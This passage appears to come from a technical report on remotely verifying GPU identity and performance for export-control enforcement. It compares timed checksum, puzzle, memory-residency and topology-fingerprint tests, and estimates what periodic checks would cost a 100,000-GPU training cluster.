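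This works only if nobody can write a faster version of the checksum, because a cheat could use the time saved to forge the answer. Nvidia publishes very little about its GPUs' machine instructions, so Ivanov and colleagues decoded the format themselves and wrote the loop by hand. Their version ran about 230 percent faster than the one Nvidia's tools produced. In an earlier version of the paper, Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) claimed that nobody could optimise the code further because it already ran at the GPU's peak. The published version drops that claim and suggests an existing mathematical method for anyone who wants provable guarantees. The change was sensible, since a fully busy GPU might still be doing a longer calculation than necessary.

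An attacker could also run an altered copy of the function while pointing its reads at a clean copy. To counter this, SAGE can include code that rewrites itself on every pass, changing the shift amount in one instruction to a value taken from the current checksum. The attacker would then have to update both copies on every pass, which slows the attack.

### Random numbers from a race

Once the checksum passes, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key to protect later commands and data. To do this, the GPU needs a random number that an attacker who has read all the code cannot predict. SAGE generates it from race conditions, in which many threads access the same memory location at once and their changes take effect in an unpredictable order. This yields 4 kilobytes a second, so a 256-bit number takes about 8 milliseconds. The output passed the standard statistical tests of randomness,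 but a predictable generator can also pass them, so the results do not rule out an attacker influencing the races.

The checksum also serves as a short-lived password. Only the real function should produce it so quickly, so the GPU uses it to authenticate its half of the key exchange. Ivanov and colleagues checked the protocol with software for proving security properties and found it sound, assuming the checksum stays secret for that short time. The resulting key links later traffic to the device that computed the checksum. Chutes' GraVal also tries to link traffic to a device, but it starts from an identifier that any administrator can read.

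### The time limit and the margin

The table shows the four versions that Ivanov and colleagues timed. The last column gives the time an AMD server took to compute the correct checksum.

| Version | GPU time | Share of peak speed | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 0.4941 s | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Basic loop with one extra instruction | 0.4977 s | 98% | 21.6 s |
| With self-modifying code | 0.1309 s | 75% | 10 s |
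| With self-modifying code and an inner loop | 12.40 s | 100% | 497 s |

They timed 100 runs of the basic loop and set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. The standard deviation was 0.0009 seconds. About 0.5 percent of honest runs would exceed the limit, and the verifier would then repeat the test. To imitate a cheat, they added one instruction that does nothing to a loop of 428 instructions. The fastest time they report with the added instruction was 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit.

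SAGE's narrow timing margin on one GPU applies only to the basic loop, which has no defence against the copying trick. The defence is self-modifying code, which requires the GPU to reload the changed instruction on each pass. The only way to force this on an A100 is to make the loop longer than the instruction cache. That leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity idle, and a cheat could use it. Adding an inner loop restores full speed, but checking then takes more than eight minutes on the AMD server and 39 minutes on an Intel one, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They have not shown the narrow margin and the full defence working in the same program. They think Nvidia could solve the problem with a small hardware change, an instruction that clears the cache.

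Even the basic version takes an ordinary AMD server 44 times as long to check as the GPU takes to run it. A verifier who picks the challenges can compute the answers beforehand, but doing so for 10,000 chips would take the server 60 hours. A trusted A100 could do it in under an hour and a half.

SAGE takes little of the GPU's time. After the check, commands and data pass through SAGE's own program, which adds less than 5 percent to the running time of any task longer than about 14 milliseconds. In the 2022 version, Ivanov and colleagues measured the check at about 760 million clock cycles, or half a second, which is negligible for a daily test. Multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices took 215 million cycles.

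### What SAGE takes for granted

Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier already knows the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed, and that the hardware and firmware are trustworthy. They want to stop remote attackers who have tampered with the software, and they expect the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider to vouch for the hardware. Under export controls, the owner is the suspect, and the verifier wants to find out the GPU's model, among other things.

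The verifier also has to be in the same machine, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU. Ivanov and colleagues suggest tuning the test so that relaying the challenge to another computer would exceed the time limit. The limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, so an identical A100 more than about 230 kilometres away could not answer in time. A GPU that ran the checksum 10 percent faster would save about 45 milliseconds, enough to relay the challenge over 4,500 kilometres of fibre and back. The 2022 version dealt with faster GPUs in the same machine by assuming that the test always runs on the fastest one present, which a remote verifier cannot confirm.

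The time limit also came from one A100. If A100s vary in speed as much as the older V100s in American research clusters, nearly four in ten healthy ones would exceed a limit 0.5 percent above the average. A verifier would then need a separate limit for each chip.

### Four workloads from 2026

Monfared and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that neither the GPU nor its host can be trusted. They built four workloads to judge from timing alone whether a GPU is busy, and tested them on the H100 and on the T4, an older and cheaper Nvidia data-centre card.

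In the hash search, the GPU looks for an input whose hash falls below a target. The hash function, Argon2id, needs a lot of memory, set here at 1 megabyte per thread, so that custom chips gain less of an advantage. Finding a solution depends on luck, as in io.net's puzzle, so the verifier has to time several. Suppose that the slowest acceptable GPU solves *λ* puzzles a second, that network delay adds *t*₀ to each, and that *n* puzzles take a total time *S*. Monfared and colleagues accept the GPU if

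*S* ≤ *χ*² / 2*λ* + *n t*₀,

where *χ*² is a value from standard statistical tables that depends on *n* and on the false-alarm rate the verifier will accept. For 20 puzzles and a 5 percent rate, the first term is about 27.9/*λ*, or 39 percent more than the average time of 20/*λ*. The simpler rule of comparing the average time with 1/*λ* would reject a GPU of exactly the minimum speed almost half the time.

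An idle T4 averaged 19.0 seconds per puzzle. It averaged 51.6 seconds while also running Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters that filled about 9 gigabytes of its memory. With a time limit based on the idle speed, the card would have to finish 20 puzzles within about 530 seconds. A T4 slowed by the language model would pass by luck about once in 200 tests. The drawback is that the test would take more than six minutes even on an idle card.

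The sequential delay is much more regular. The GPU starts with a number *g*, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *N*, and repeats this *T* times. The result is

*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *N*.

Nobody knows how to get the result without doing every squaring in order unless they have the two prime factors of *N*, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The T4 took an average of 5.216 seconds to run 256 chains in parallel, each about a million squarings long, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling *T* almost exactly doubled the time.

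Checking the answer also takes only a few short calculations. The prover sends a second number, *π* = *g*^⌊2^*T*/*q*⌋ mod *N*, where *q* is a prime derived from a hash of the inputs and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The verifier calculates the remainder *r* = 2^*T* mod *q* and confirms that *π*^*q* · *g*^*r* equals *y* mod *N*.

The delay is weak evidence of an AI accelerator, though, because it uses none of the tensor cores and ordinary processors are good at long chains of dependent steps. Each squaring took a T4 thread about 5 microseconds. If a processor core could do one in a microsecond, about 50 cores would match the whole card.

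### The matrix puzzle

The third workload runs on the H100's tensor cores. For each attempt, the GPU generates two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices from a seed, multiplies them, and hashes the product together with the seed. At difficulty *d*, one attempt in 2^*d* should produce a hash below the target.

The reported times do not fit this description. At difficulty 10 the H100 averaged 1.321 seconds, but 1,024 products of that size take about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. Finishing in that time would require more than 50 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The program may get many attempts out of each product or measure difficulty in another way. In a second experiment with the same stated difficulty and matrix size, the idle H100 took 2.258 seconds. A verifier should therefore not take a time limit from these figures, although they still show how much other work slows the GPU.

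Rounding also creates a loophole in the puzzle. Monfared and colleagues note that a check of floating-point results has to accept small differences. A cheat could then multiply one pair of matrices and repeatedly change the last digit of one entry of the product, rehashing it each time until a hash falls below the target. The later attempts would need almost no matrix multiplication. Monfared and colleagues also mention exact modular arithmetic, which would close the loophole because only one product would be correct.

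The table shows how much each of the three timed puzzles slowed down when the GPU was also running Qwen2.5-7B.

| Workload | GPU | Alone | Beside the 7B model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 s | 51.6 s | 2.7 times |
| Sequential delay | T4 | 5.1 s | 9.3 s | 1.8 times |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.8 s | 1.7 times |

The other model's size does not reliably predict the slowdown. Llama 2, which filled 12 gigabytes of the T4's memory, raised the sequential delay to only 6.0 seconds, less than the smaller Qwen model did. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models mostly use the tensor cores, while others mostly use the general-purpose cores, which the squaring also needs.

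The slowdown that helps detect hidden work also makes a chip harder to identify. The H100 took 4.7 seconds on the matrix puzzle while running a 72-billion-parameter model, about twice as long as when it was idle. An idle device with half the H100's speed would take about as long, so a verifier who wants to identify the chip has to require the owner to stop other work first.

### Memory residency

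The fourth workload tests whether data stays in the GPU's memory. The GPU fills part of its memory with random data (60 gigabytes in the H100 experiments). At a random moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU must return a hash that depends on the nonce and on scattered pieces of the data. If the owner has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for something else, each piece has to come over the slower PCIe connection.

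In 550 tests, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect over a network with a 25-millisecond delay. The smaller language models fit in GPU memory alongside the test data and did not change the timing. The 72-billion-parameter model needed 48 gigabytes, so part of the test data spilled into main memory and delayed the answer.

Monfared and colleagues compared the GPU's own memory only with main memory. A cheater with several GPUs could keep the data on a neighbouring GPU instead. NVLink is about seven times as fast as PCIe, so the timing gap would probably shrink to around 50 milliseconds. That might still be detectable, but the time limit would have to be much tighter.

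Monfared and colleagues also tried to tie the answer to the GPU's model. Different models round floating-point numbers slightly differently, so a fixed series of matrix operations produces a pattern of small errors typical of the model. The GPU hashes this pattern and uses the result to scramble the stored data before the test. Because the operations and their input are fixed, every H100 produces the same hash. A cheat could obtain it once from a genuine card and use it on any other, and they accept that this is not a secure binding.

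The design runs the three puzzles continuously. In ten-minute trials on a GPU that was also serving a language model, they raised power use, took up memory and noticeably slowed the model. The residency test had almost no effect on power or speed, but it occupied 60 GB throughout, which would leave 20 GB on an 80 GB H100, too little for most AI work. A verifier who only wants to confirm that the memory exists could have the GPU fill it just before the test and release it afterwards.

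Monfared and colleagues present these results as indicators, not proof. They did not set formal pass thresholds or estimate how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a dishonest one. The results are useful for choosing a workload, but a regulator could not yet use them for enforcement.

### Recognising a chip from its memory delays

A time limit on a calculation shows only a minimum speed, so a newer GPU can always pass for an older one. In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay described a test that avoids this weakness by measuring the layout of the chip. Their program identifies each of the GPU's processing blocks and times each one's reads from 64 places spread across the memory, bypassing the caches. It uses the resulting table of delays to group blocks with similar patterns.

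On a V100 the blocks did not divide into groups. On an H200 they split into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's half of the memory system took 31 clock cycles longer. Nvidia's B200 has two pieces of silicon in one package. Its blocks split into two groups of 74, and crossing between the pieces added 30 cycles. One full reading takes about 2.5 seconds. A B200 is faster than an H200, but it would show the wrong pattern if passed off as an H200. The H100 and H200 use the same chip with different memory, so this test would probably not distinguish them.

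Alpay and Alpay summarise the measurements in a certificate, a short record with hashes that anyone can check without a GPU. They also use the finer details of the delays as a fingerprint of the individual card. During six hours of heavy load on an RTX 5090, each block's delays typically varied by only 0.09 cycles. The fingerprint distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time, but Alpay and Alpay did not test two cards of the same model. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that the fingerprint can tell such cards apart. The missing test matters for relays, because a smuggler would most likely forward the challenge to another card of the same model.

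The test is meant for a customer who rents a GPU and runs the program himself. A regulator would get the certificate from the owner, and the hashes would show only that the numbers had not changed since they were recorded. The owner could invent plausible delays, because the pattern does not depend on a nonce.

| Requirement | SAGE | Matrix puzzle | Memory residency | Topology certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
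| Fresh input | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer cheap to check | No | Yes, if the GPU returns the whole product | Only with a copy of the data | Yes |
| Speed only the claimed model reaches | No, the verifier must know the model | No, shows a minimum speed | No | No speed test, but separates some generations |
| Load on the whole chip | General-purpose cores and registers | Tensor cores | Most of the memory | Paths to memory |
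| Answer tied to the device key | No, creates a temporary key | No | No | No, offers a fingerprint |
| Healthy chips pass reliably | 0.5% false alarms on one chip | Not measured | Not measured | Stable on one chip for six hours |
| Bearable cost | Half a second | High if continuous | Up to 60 GB of memory | About 2.5 seconds |

### DCGM's matrix test as a challenge

Nvidia's sample settings for the H100 PCIe start DCGM's matrix test with 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. The stock test takes no outside input and reports only whether the card passed, but its arithmetic is a convenient base for a challenge.

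Suppose the verifier sends a 128-bit nonce and the GPU generates two matrices, *A* and *B*, from it. Multiplying them takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or 72 milliseconds at DCGM's target of 15,375 GFLOPS. A healthy card running at 80 percent of its rated peak takes about 27 milliseconds, and a card 5 percent slower would finish 1.3 milliseconds later. The verifier could not detect that difference over a connection between Singapore and the eastern United States, where a round trip takes 200 milliseconds or more and can vary by tens of milliseconds.

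A chain of 1,000 products takes the healthy card 27 seconds and the slow one more than a second longer. The time limit has to be based on the speed of real cards, because at DCGM's target the chain would take 72 seconds, and an A100 at its peak could finish it in 56.

The verifier must also choose carefully how to link the products. In Monfared and colleagues' puzzle, the GPU gets each new seed by hashing the previous seed, without using the product. Anyone can therefore compute all the seeds up front and split the products among ten cheap GPUs. If the GPU instead kept multiplying the result by *B*, a cheat could use repeated squaring to finish in about 15 products instead of 1,000. Keeping only the last eight bits of each number would not prevent this, because repeated squaring works on remainders too.

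A safer chain hashes each finished matrix product and generates the next two matrices from the hash, so each product must be finished before the next can start. Two cards can still share the work within a product, because each could calculate half the rows and send the other only a short hash. The chain therefore establishes a minimum for total computing power, whether it comes from one card or two.

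### Freivalds' check

To test whether a matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier can use the random check described earlier, which compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. Rūsiņš Freivalds published this check in 1977. If *C* is wrong, the matrix *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one non-zero entry, say in row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero. If the other entries of *r* are fixed, changing *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes entry *i* of *Dr* by *D*ᵢⱼ, which is not zero, so at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ can make that entry zero. The check therefore misses a wrong product with a probability of at most one half.

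Each round of checking takes about 200 million multiplications for matrices of this size, compared with 550 billion for computing the product. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

With exact whole numbers, the verifier can check faster by working modulo a large prime *p* and drawing each random number from all *p* possible values instead of from 0 and 1. By the same argument, at most one of the *p* choices for *r*ⱼ hides the error. A single round with a prime of about 60 bits is far more reliable than twenty rounds with zeros and ones.

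Floating-point arithmetic loses part of this advantage. The two sides differ slightly even when the GPU computes correctly, so the verifier must accept any difference below a tolerance, and a cheat may be able to hide small errors within that tolerance.

### Returning the matrix or a hash

Freivalds' check requires the whole product matrix. At four bytes per number, that is about 270 megabytes, which takes around two seconds to send at one gigabit per second. The transfer would take much longer than the calculation, so the verifier should exclude it from the timing. The GPU can first send a 32-byte hash of the matrix, which ends the timing and commits the prover to one answer, and then send the matrix.

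The alternative is to send only the hash, which the verifier can check only by repeating the calculation. One trusted H100 could prepare the answers to about 3,200 chains a day. If the GPU used floating-point numbers, the verifier also needs the same model of GPU with the same software, because another model would round differently and produce an unrelated hash. Matching hashes would therefore be some evidence of the GPU's model as well as its speed, but a software update that changed the rounding could make every updated card fail.

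Returning every product in a chain of 1,000 would mean sending about 270 gigabytes, but the verifier can check a sample instead. The GPU sends the 32-kilobyte list of 1,000 hashes before the deadline. The verifier then picks ten products at random. The GPU recalculates each one from the hash before it in the list and sends all ten in full, a total of 2.7 gigabytes. The verifier checks each product with Freivalds' method and confirms that it matches its hash in the list.

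A cheater whose card is only half as fast as required would have to skip about 500 products and invent their hashes. Ten random picks would miss all the invented hashes about once in 1,000 tests. If the card were only 10 percent too slow, the cheater would need to skip just 100 products, and ten picks would miss them about a third of the time. The verifier would then need 50 picks, or 13 gigabytes, to have a more than 99 percent chance of catching the cheater.

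### Using the tensor cores and the memory

Exact integer arithmetic would make both the repeated calculation and the check reliable, and the tensor cores can multiply 8-bit integers. But at its peak, an H100 PCIe could multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in less than a millisecond, so the GPU might spend more time generating and hashing the matrices than multiplying them. Multiplying two 32,768 × 32,768 matrices would take about 47 milliseconds, but the product would fill 4.3 gigabytes, and a sample of ten would mean sending 43 gigabytes. The verifier has to balance the amount of data sent against the share of the test that runs on the tensor cores.

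The challenge also has to fill the memory. Two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices in 32-bit form and their product take up about 800 megabytes, or 1 percent of an 80 GB card. To use more, the GPU could prepare about 220 matrices at the start, enough to fill 60 gigabytes, and use each product's hash to choose which two to multiply next. A card without enough memory would have to keep the matrices in main memory and fetch two for every product, which takes about 8 milliseconds over PCIe and makes a 27-millisecond step roughly 30 percent slower. It could not fetch them ahead of time, because the choice depends on the hash of the previous product.

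Regenerating a matrix must take longer than fetching it, or the card could store only a seed. Argon2id, which builds each block of data from earlier ones, could generate the matrices. The verifier would have to build the same 60 gigabytes to check the sampled products, which is practical on one large server if many cards receive the same nonce at the same moment. But cards with the same nonce would also have the same answers, so one fast card could supply the hashes for the rest. Separate nonces prevent that, but the verifier must then build a new 60 gigabytes for every card it tests.

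## The cost of periodic checks on a 100,000-GPU training cluster

A one-second test wastes almost no compute on a GPU that works alone, but it can waste a great deal in a training cluster, where one late GPU delays all the others. For example, a cluster might have 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, or nodes, with eight GPUs each, all working on one job.

Training on a cluster this large is normally synchronous. Each GPU works on its share of the data or the model, and the GPUs must exchange results before any of them can start the next step, so they all wait for the slowest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step takes about 20 seconds on average in Meta's largest training runs.

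### DCGM on the whole cluster

The table applies Nvidia's upper time limits for eight-GPU Hopper servers to the whole cluster. The fourth column adds ten minutes for restarting the job after each test, the longest recovery time Salpekar and colleagues found at this scale.

| Test on all nodes at once | Testing time per week | Share of the week | Share with restarts | GPU-hours of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
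| Level 2, every day | 73.5 minutes | 0.73% | 1.42% | 122,500 |
| Level 3, once a week | 35 minutes | 0.35% | 0.45% | 58,333 |
| Level 4, once a week | 2.25 hours | 1.34% | 1.44% | 225,000 |

Daily level 2 tests take about half as much time per week as one weekly level 4 test, but the total lost time is nearly the same because the job has to restart seven times. The operator cannot avoid these restarts because DCGM's heavier tests need GPUs that are free of other work.

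Restarts are slow because the cluster has to find replacement GPUs, reconnect all the GPUs to each other, load the saved model and run a first training step that can take several minutes. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting 16,000 GPUs took 17 seconds and connecting 98,000 took about 200 seconds, even with Meta's own version of Nvidia's communication software. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting only 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, so an operator with less well-tuned software could lose much more than ten minutes.

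One level 3 pass over the cluster takes about 58,000 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for mid-October 2026: $2.74 per GPU-hour in an index of transactions, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. A pass costs about $160,000 at the first rate and $206,000 at the second. At the lower rate, weekly passes would cost $8.3 million a year, compared with $2.4 billion to rent the whole cluster for a year.

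One-year rental contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. In September, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the trading platform Ornn priced the H100 at $3.28, up 22 percent in a month, and the B200 at $6.75. At the top of the range, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a reserved GB200 system at $10.58 per GPU-hour. If level 3 took as long on the GB200, a pass over 100,000 GPUs would cost about $617,000 at that price.

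### One GPU at a time or all at once

A short seeded challenge, such as a chain of matrix multiplications that starts from the verifier's nonce, could replace the long diagnostics. The training time lost depends mainly on the schedule. If a one-second challenge to a single GPU stalls the whole job, testing all 100,000 GPUs one at a time takes 100,000 seconds, or about 17 percent of the week, while testing them all at once takes one second.

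If the verifier tests *N* GPUs in groups of *g* and each test takes *t* seconds, the job loses *Nt*/*g* seconds. A test 27 times as long would still take only 27 seconds a week if every GPU ran it together, but testing the cluster one GPU at a time would take 31 days.

The 17 percent is an upper limit because some stalls overlap. If every delay within a 20-second step overlapped perfectly, the job would lose at most one second per step, or about 5 percent of the week. In practice, delays on GPUs that work side by side overlap, while delays on GPUs that pass results to one another add up, so the loss would fall between about 5 and 17 percent.

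The table compares schedules for one-second tests. The last column shows how many spare genuine GPUs an owner would need to hide 1,000 decoys, assuming the time limit is long enough to forward the challenge to the spare GPUs.

| Schedule | Stall per week | What the owner knows in advance | Spare GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every GPU, one at a time | 100,000 s (17%) | Each GPU's turn comes once that week | 1 |
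| Every node, one at a time | 12,500 s (2.1%) | Each node's turn comes once that week | 8 |
| 300 random GPUs, one at a time | 300 s (0.05%) | Nothing about which or when | 1 |
| All GPUs at once, at a random moment | 1 s | Only how often tests happen on average | 1,000 |
| All GPUs at once, at an announced time | 1 s | The exact time | 1,000, but only briefly |

Testing one GPU at a time uses the most GPU time of any schedule, because the other 99,999 GPUs sit waiting. It is also easy to cheat, since any of those waiting GPUs could compute the answer for a decoy.

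An announced test of the whole cluster leaves no idle GPUs, but the owner can rent replacements. At $2.74 an hour each, renting 1,000 H100s for the hour around the test costs $2,740. If the test can come at any time, the owner has to rent them all week, for about $460,000. SemiAnalysis describes on-demand GPUs as sold out in early 2026, so in a tight market the owner might not find them at any price.

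The verifier also has to avoid a fixed number of tests per week. If each week has exactly one test, an owner tested on Monday knows he is safe until the next Monday. The verifier could instead test with a 1 in 168 chance each hour. The average would still be one test per week, but the owner couldn't use the time since the last test to predict the next one. The drawback is that any given two-week period would have about a 13 percent chance of passing without a test.

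A one-second test delays training by only one second if the job pauses and does not have to restart. A test that fills most of the GPU's memory has to move the model's data out first. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 60 milliseconds for copying a gigabyte from main memory to the GPU. If copying in the other direction is as fast, moving 60 gigabytes out and back takes about seven seconds. The pause also has to be short enough that the job's monitoring software does not mistake it for a failure. Meta's software treats a GPU that has not responded for 60 seconds as failed, so a two-minute test would trigger the recovery that the verifier was trying to avoid.

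### Failures that happen anyway

Large training jobs stop often even without regulatory checks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 job, on about 16,000 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for work such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. More than 90 percent of the elapsed time still went into useful training.

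| Job | Average time between stops | Share of time spent on useful training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs (2024) | 2.8 hours | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job, 32,000 GPUs | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta's estimate for 100,000 GPUs, full restarts | 18 minutes | 44% |
| The same, restarting only part of the job | 18 minutes | 80% |

The last two rows come from arithmetic in Salpekar and colleagues' paper. If the whole job spends 10 of every 18 minutes recovering, only 8 minutes, or 44 percent, are left for training. The 44 percent figure is optimistic because it leaves out the work that the job has to repeat. Meta's job saves a checkpoint of its progress to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. *PHOENIX* (2026) counts this repeated work among the main costs of a failure.

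Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s into 12 replicas, groups of 8,192 that each hold a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts and the other 11 carry on. Out of every 18 minutes, the job runs at full speed for 8, runs at eleven twelfths of full speed for 7, and stalls for 3, which averages to about 80 percent of full speed. They tested the recovery only once at full scale because experiments of that size are expensive.

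One failure every 18 minutes may also be too high a rate for a mature cluster. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which would be one every 50 minutes on 12,500 servers. *FFTrainer* counts only GPU faults and estimates a 91 percent chance of a breakdown within three hours for tens of thousands of GPUs, or one every 75 minutes on average if breakdowns are random.

A regulator's weekly check, a level 3 pass with a restart, takes 0.45 percent of the week. Even the best of these jobs, which ran on 32,000 GPUs, lost 3 to 5 percent to failures.

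The check might save as much time as it takes. At Meta's estimated rate, the cluster would fail about 560 times a week and lose up to ten minutes each time. A 35-minute test and its restart take 45 minutes, so preventing five of those failures could make up for the lost time. This is plausible because level 3 tests the GPUs' memory, and memory faults caused 23 percent of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, more than anything else. But level 3 can miss intermittent faults, and operators already remove GPUs that malfunction.

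### Checkpoints, spare nodes and rolling tests

The operator can reduce the training time lost to a planned test by saving a checkpoint just before it. An unannounced test that stops the job at a random moment would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, half the interval between Meta's checkpoints. A surprise level 3 test would therefore take about 62 minutes of training time instead of 45. The verifier could let the operator finish the current step and save the model first, but the minute or two of warning would also help a cheating operator who has to switch on a relay.

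A rolling schedule tests a few nodes at a time while spare nodes take their place. If the verifier wants a level 3 test of each node every four weeks (40,320 minutes), and each test takes a node out for 35 minutes, the average number of nodes out for testing is 12,500 × 35 / 40,320, or about 11. That is less than 0.1 percent of the cluster. Some operators already keep a far larger share of nodes in reserve. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports a job on 60 nodes with four others in reserve for hardware failures.

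Swapping the nodes is harder than finding spares. The verifier would have to test about 446 nodes a day. If each swap restarted a synchronous job and took ten minutes, the swaps would take 74 hours per day, so the operator has to make them during stops that happen anyway. With a failure every 18 minutes, the operator could replace about six nodes during each recovery and return them to service two recoveries later, when their tests have finished. This would require only 11 or 12 spares. If the operator instead swapped nodes only at a daily maintenance stop, all 446 would be out until the next day, which would require 3.6 percent more hardware.

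Meta's replicas could also be tested one at a time, but this can use more machine time than stopping the whole cluster once. Taking each of the 12 replicas out for a 35-minute test uses as much machine time as stopping the whole cluster for 35 minutes. If taking out and readmitting each replica also stalls the others for three minutes, as a failure does, the 12 stalls add 36 minutes. The total is 71 minutes, compared with 45 for stopping everything once. *PHOENIX* proposes swapping in spare nodes without a full restart, which would reduce the machine time lost to rolling tests if it works at this scale.

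Rolling tests also have the weakness of testing GPUs in small groups. If only 11 nodes are tested at a time, an operator could use the same 88 genuine GPUs to pass the tests for any number of decoys.

A verifier could test nodes during repair, when they are already out of the job, but testing only then would leave much of the cluster untested for a year. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, each server would cause one about every 14 months on average. A decoy that never reported a fault would never be tested.

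Recovery periods are more useful for testing the nodes that did not fail. Almost all the GPUs are waiting while the job restarts, so a one-second challenge to all of them need not delay it. Operators already do something similar. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a system for jobs on more than 10,000 GPUs in which a failure suspends training on every node, and the nodes run self-diagnostics before the job resumes.

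The operator would have to tell the verifier when a recovery starts, so a cheating operator could delay the notice until its spare GPUs were ready. The verifier could limit this by requiring a minimum number of notices per day and testing during only a few of those recoveries, chosen at random. With 80 notices a day, a cheating operator would need to have the spares ready 80 times. SuperBench's method of testing the servers most likely to fail would not help, because the operator could keep the spares' fault records clean.

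### Power swings and wear

Testing all GPUs at once also affects the power supply. The server version of the H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the equipment. If a test began while the GPUs were idle, most of this load could appear within a fraction of a second.

Synchronous training already causes such swings. During the Llama 3 run, power consumption could rise or fall by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or for each other. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) says the largest swings reach hundreds of megawatts within seconds. These swings can disturb the local voltage, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that they also speed up metal fatigue in the turbine shafts of power stations.

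A weekly challenge adds one power swing to those from about 30,000 training steps, so it hardly matters. It matters even less if the challenge directly follows heavy computation, because matrix multiplication draws about as much power as training and the load stays nearly level.

The job's protection against power swings may delay training longer than the test does. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately shut down one replica, all 98,000 GPUs stalled, which triggered power-smoothing software that added a 45-second delay. They have since found a way to avoid this delay. A one-second test that incurred it would stall training for 46 seconds, still less than 0.01 percent of the week.

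DCGM's level 4 needs more caution because it includes a pulse test. If all 12,500 nodes started the test together, their power demand could rise and fall in sync. Power grids have natural frequencies at which generators can speed up and slow down against each other, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) finds that slow, regular changes in a data centre's demand can excite these oscillations. An operator would have to start the nodes at different times, which would take longer and leave some GPUs free to help others.

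A weekly level 3 test adds little wear to chips that already run near full load day and night. A weekly level 4 test would add about 20 hours of pulse testing a year. It is unclear how much this would shorten the hardware's life, but an attestation scheme does not need pulse testing.

### How many GPUs to check

A verifier who only wants to know whether a cluster contains decoys does not have to check every GPU. If a share *f* of the GPUs are decoys, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one decoy is therefore

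1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the GPUs are decoys, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one decoy is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 percent. Reliability engineers use the same formula to calculate the chance of at least one failure. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) cites a daily failure rate of 1.5 percent per node at Alibaba. For 1,000 GPUs in 125 nodes, that gives an 84.8 percent chance of at least one failure a day.

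The verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95 percent chance of success. The cluster's size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The last column of the table assumes that one genuine GPU in a thousand fails the test.

| Decoys among 100,000 GPUs | Checks needed for 95% | Decoys found on average | False alarms on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 3 | 0.3 |
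| 100 | 2,995 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 29,956 | 3 | 30 |

The formula slightly overstates the work in the last row, because it allows for checking the same GPU twice. If the verifier never repeats a GPU, about 25,900 checks are enough to find one of ten decoys.

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. If the decoys are whole dummy servers, like the shells in the Super Micro case, the eight GPUs in a node are either all genuine or all fake. A verifier who saves time by testing 300 GPUs in 38 nodes then has only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding any of the 1 percent that are fake falls to 32 percent. Testing one GPU in each of 300 nodes is better.

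The chance of detection also falls when the test sometimes passes a decoy. If the test catches a decoy with probability *d*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. With *d* = 0.5, 300 checks catch at least one decoy 78 percent of the time, and the verifier needs about 600 to get back to 95 percent.

Spare genuine GPUs weaken sampling much more. A cluster with 1,000 decoys and nine spares would fail only about one in 1,000 tests of 300 GPUs at once.

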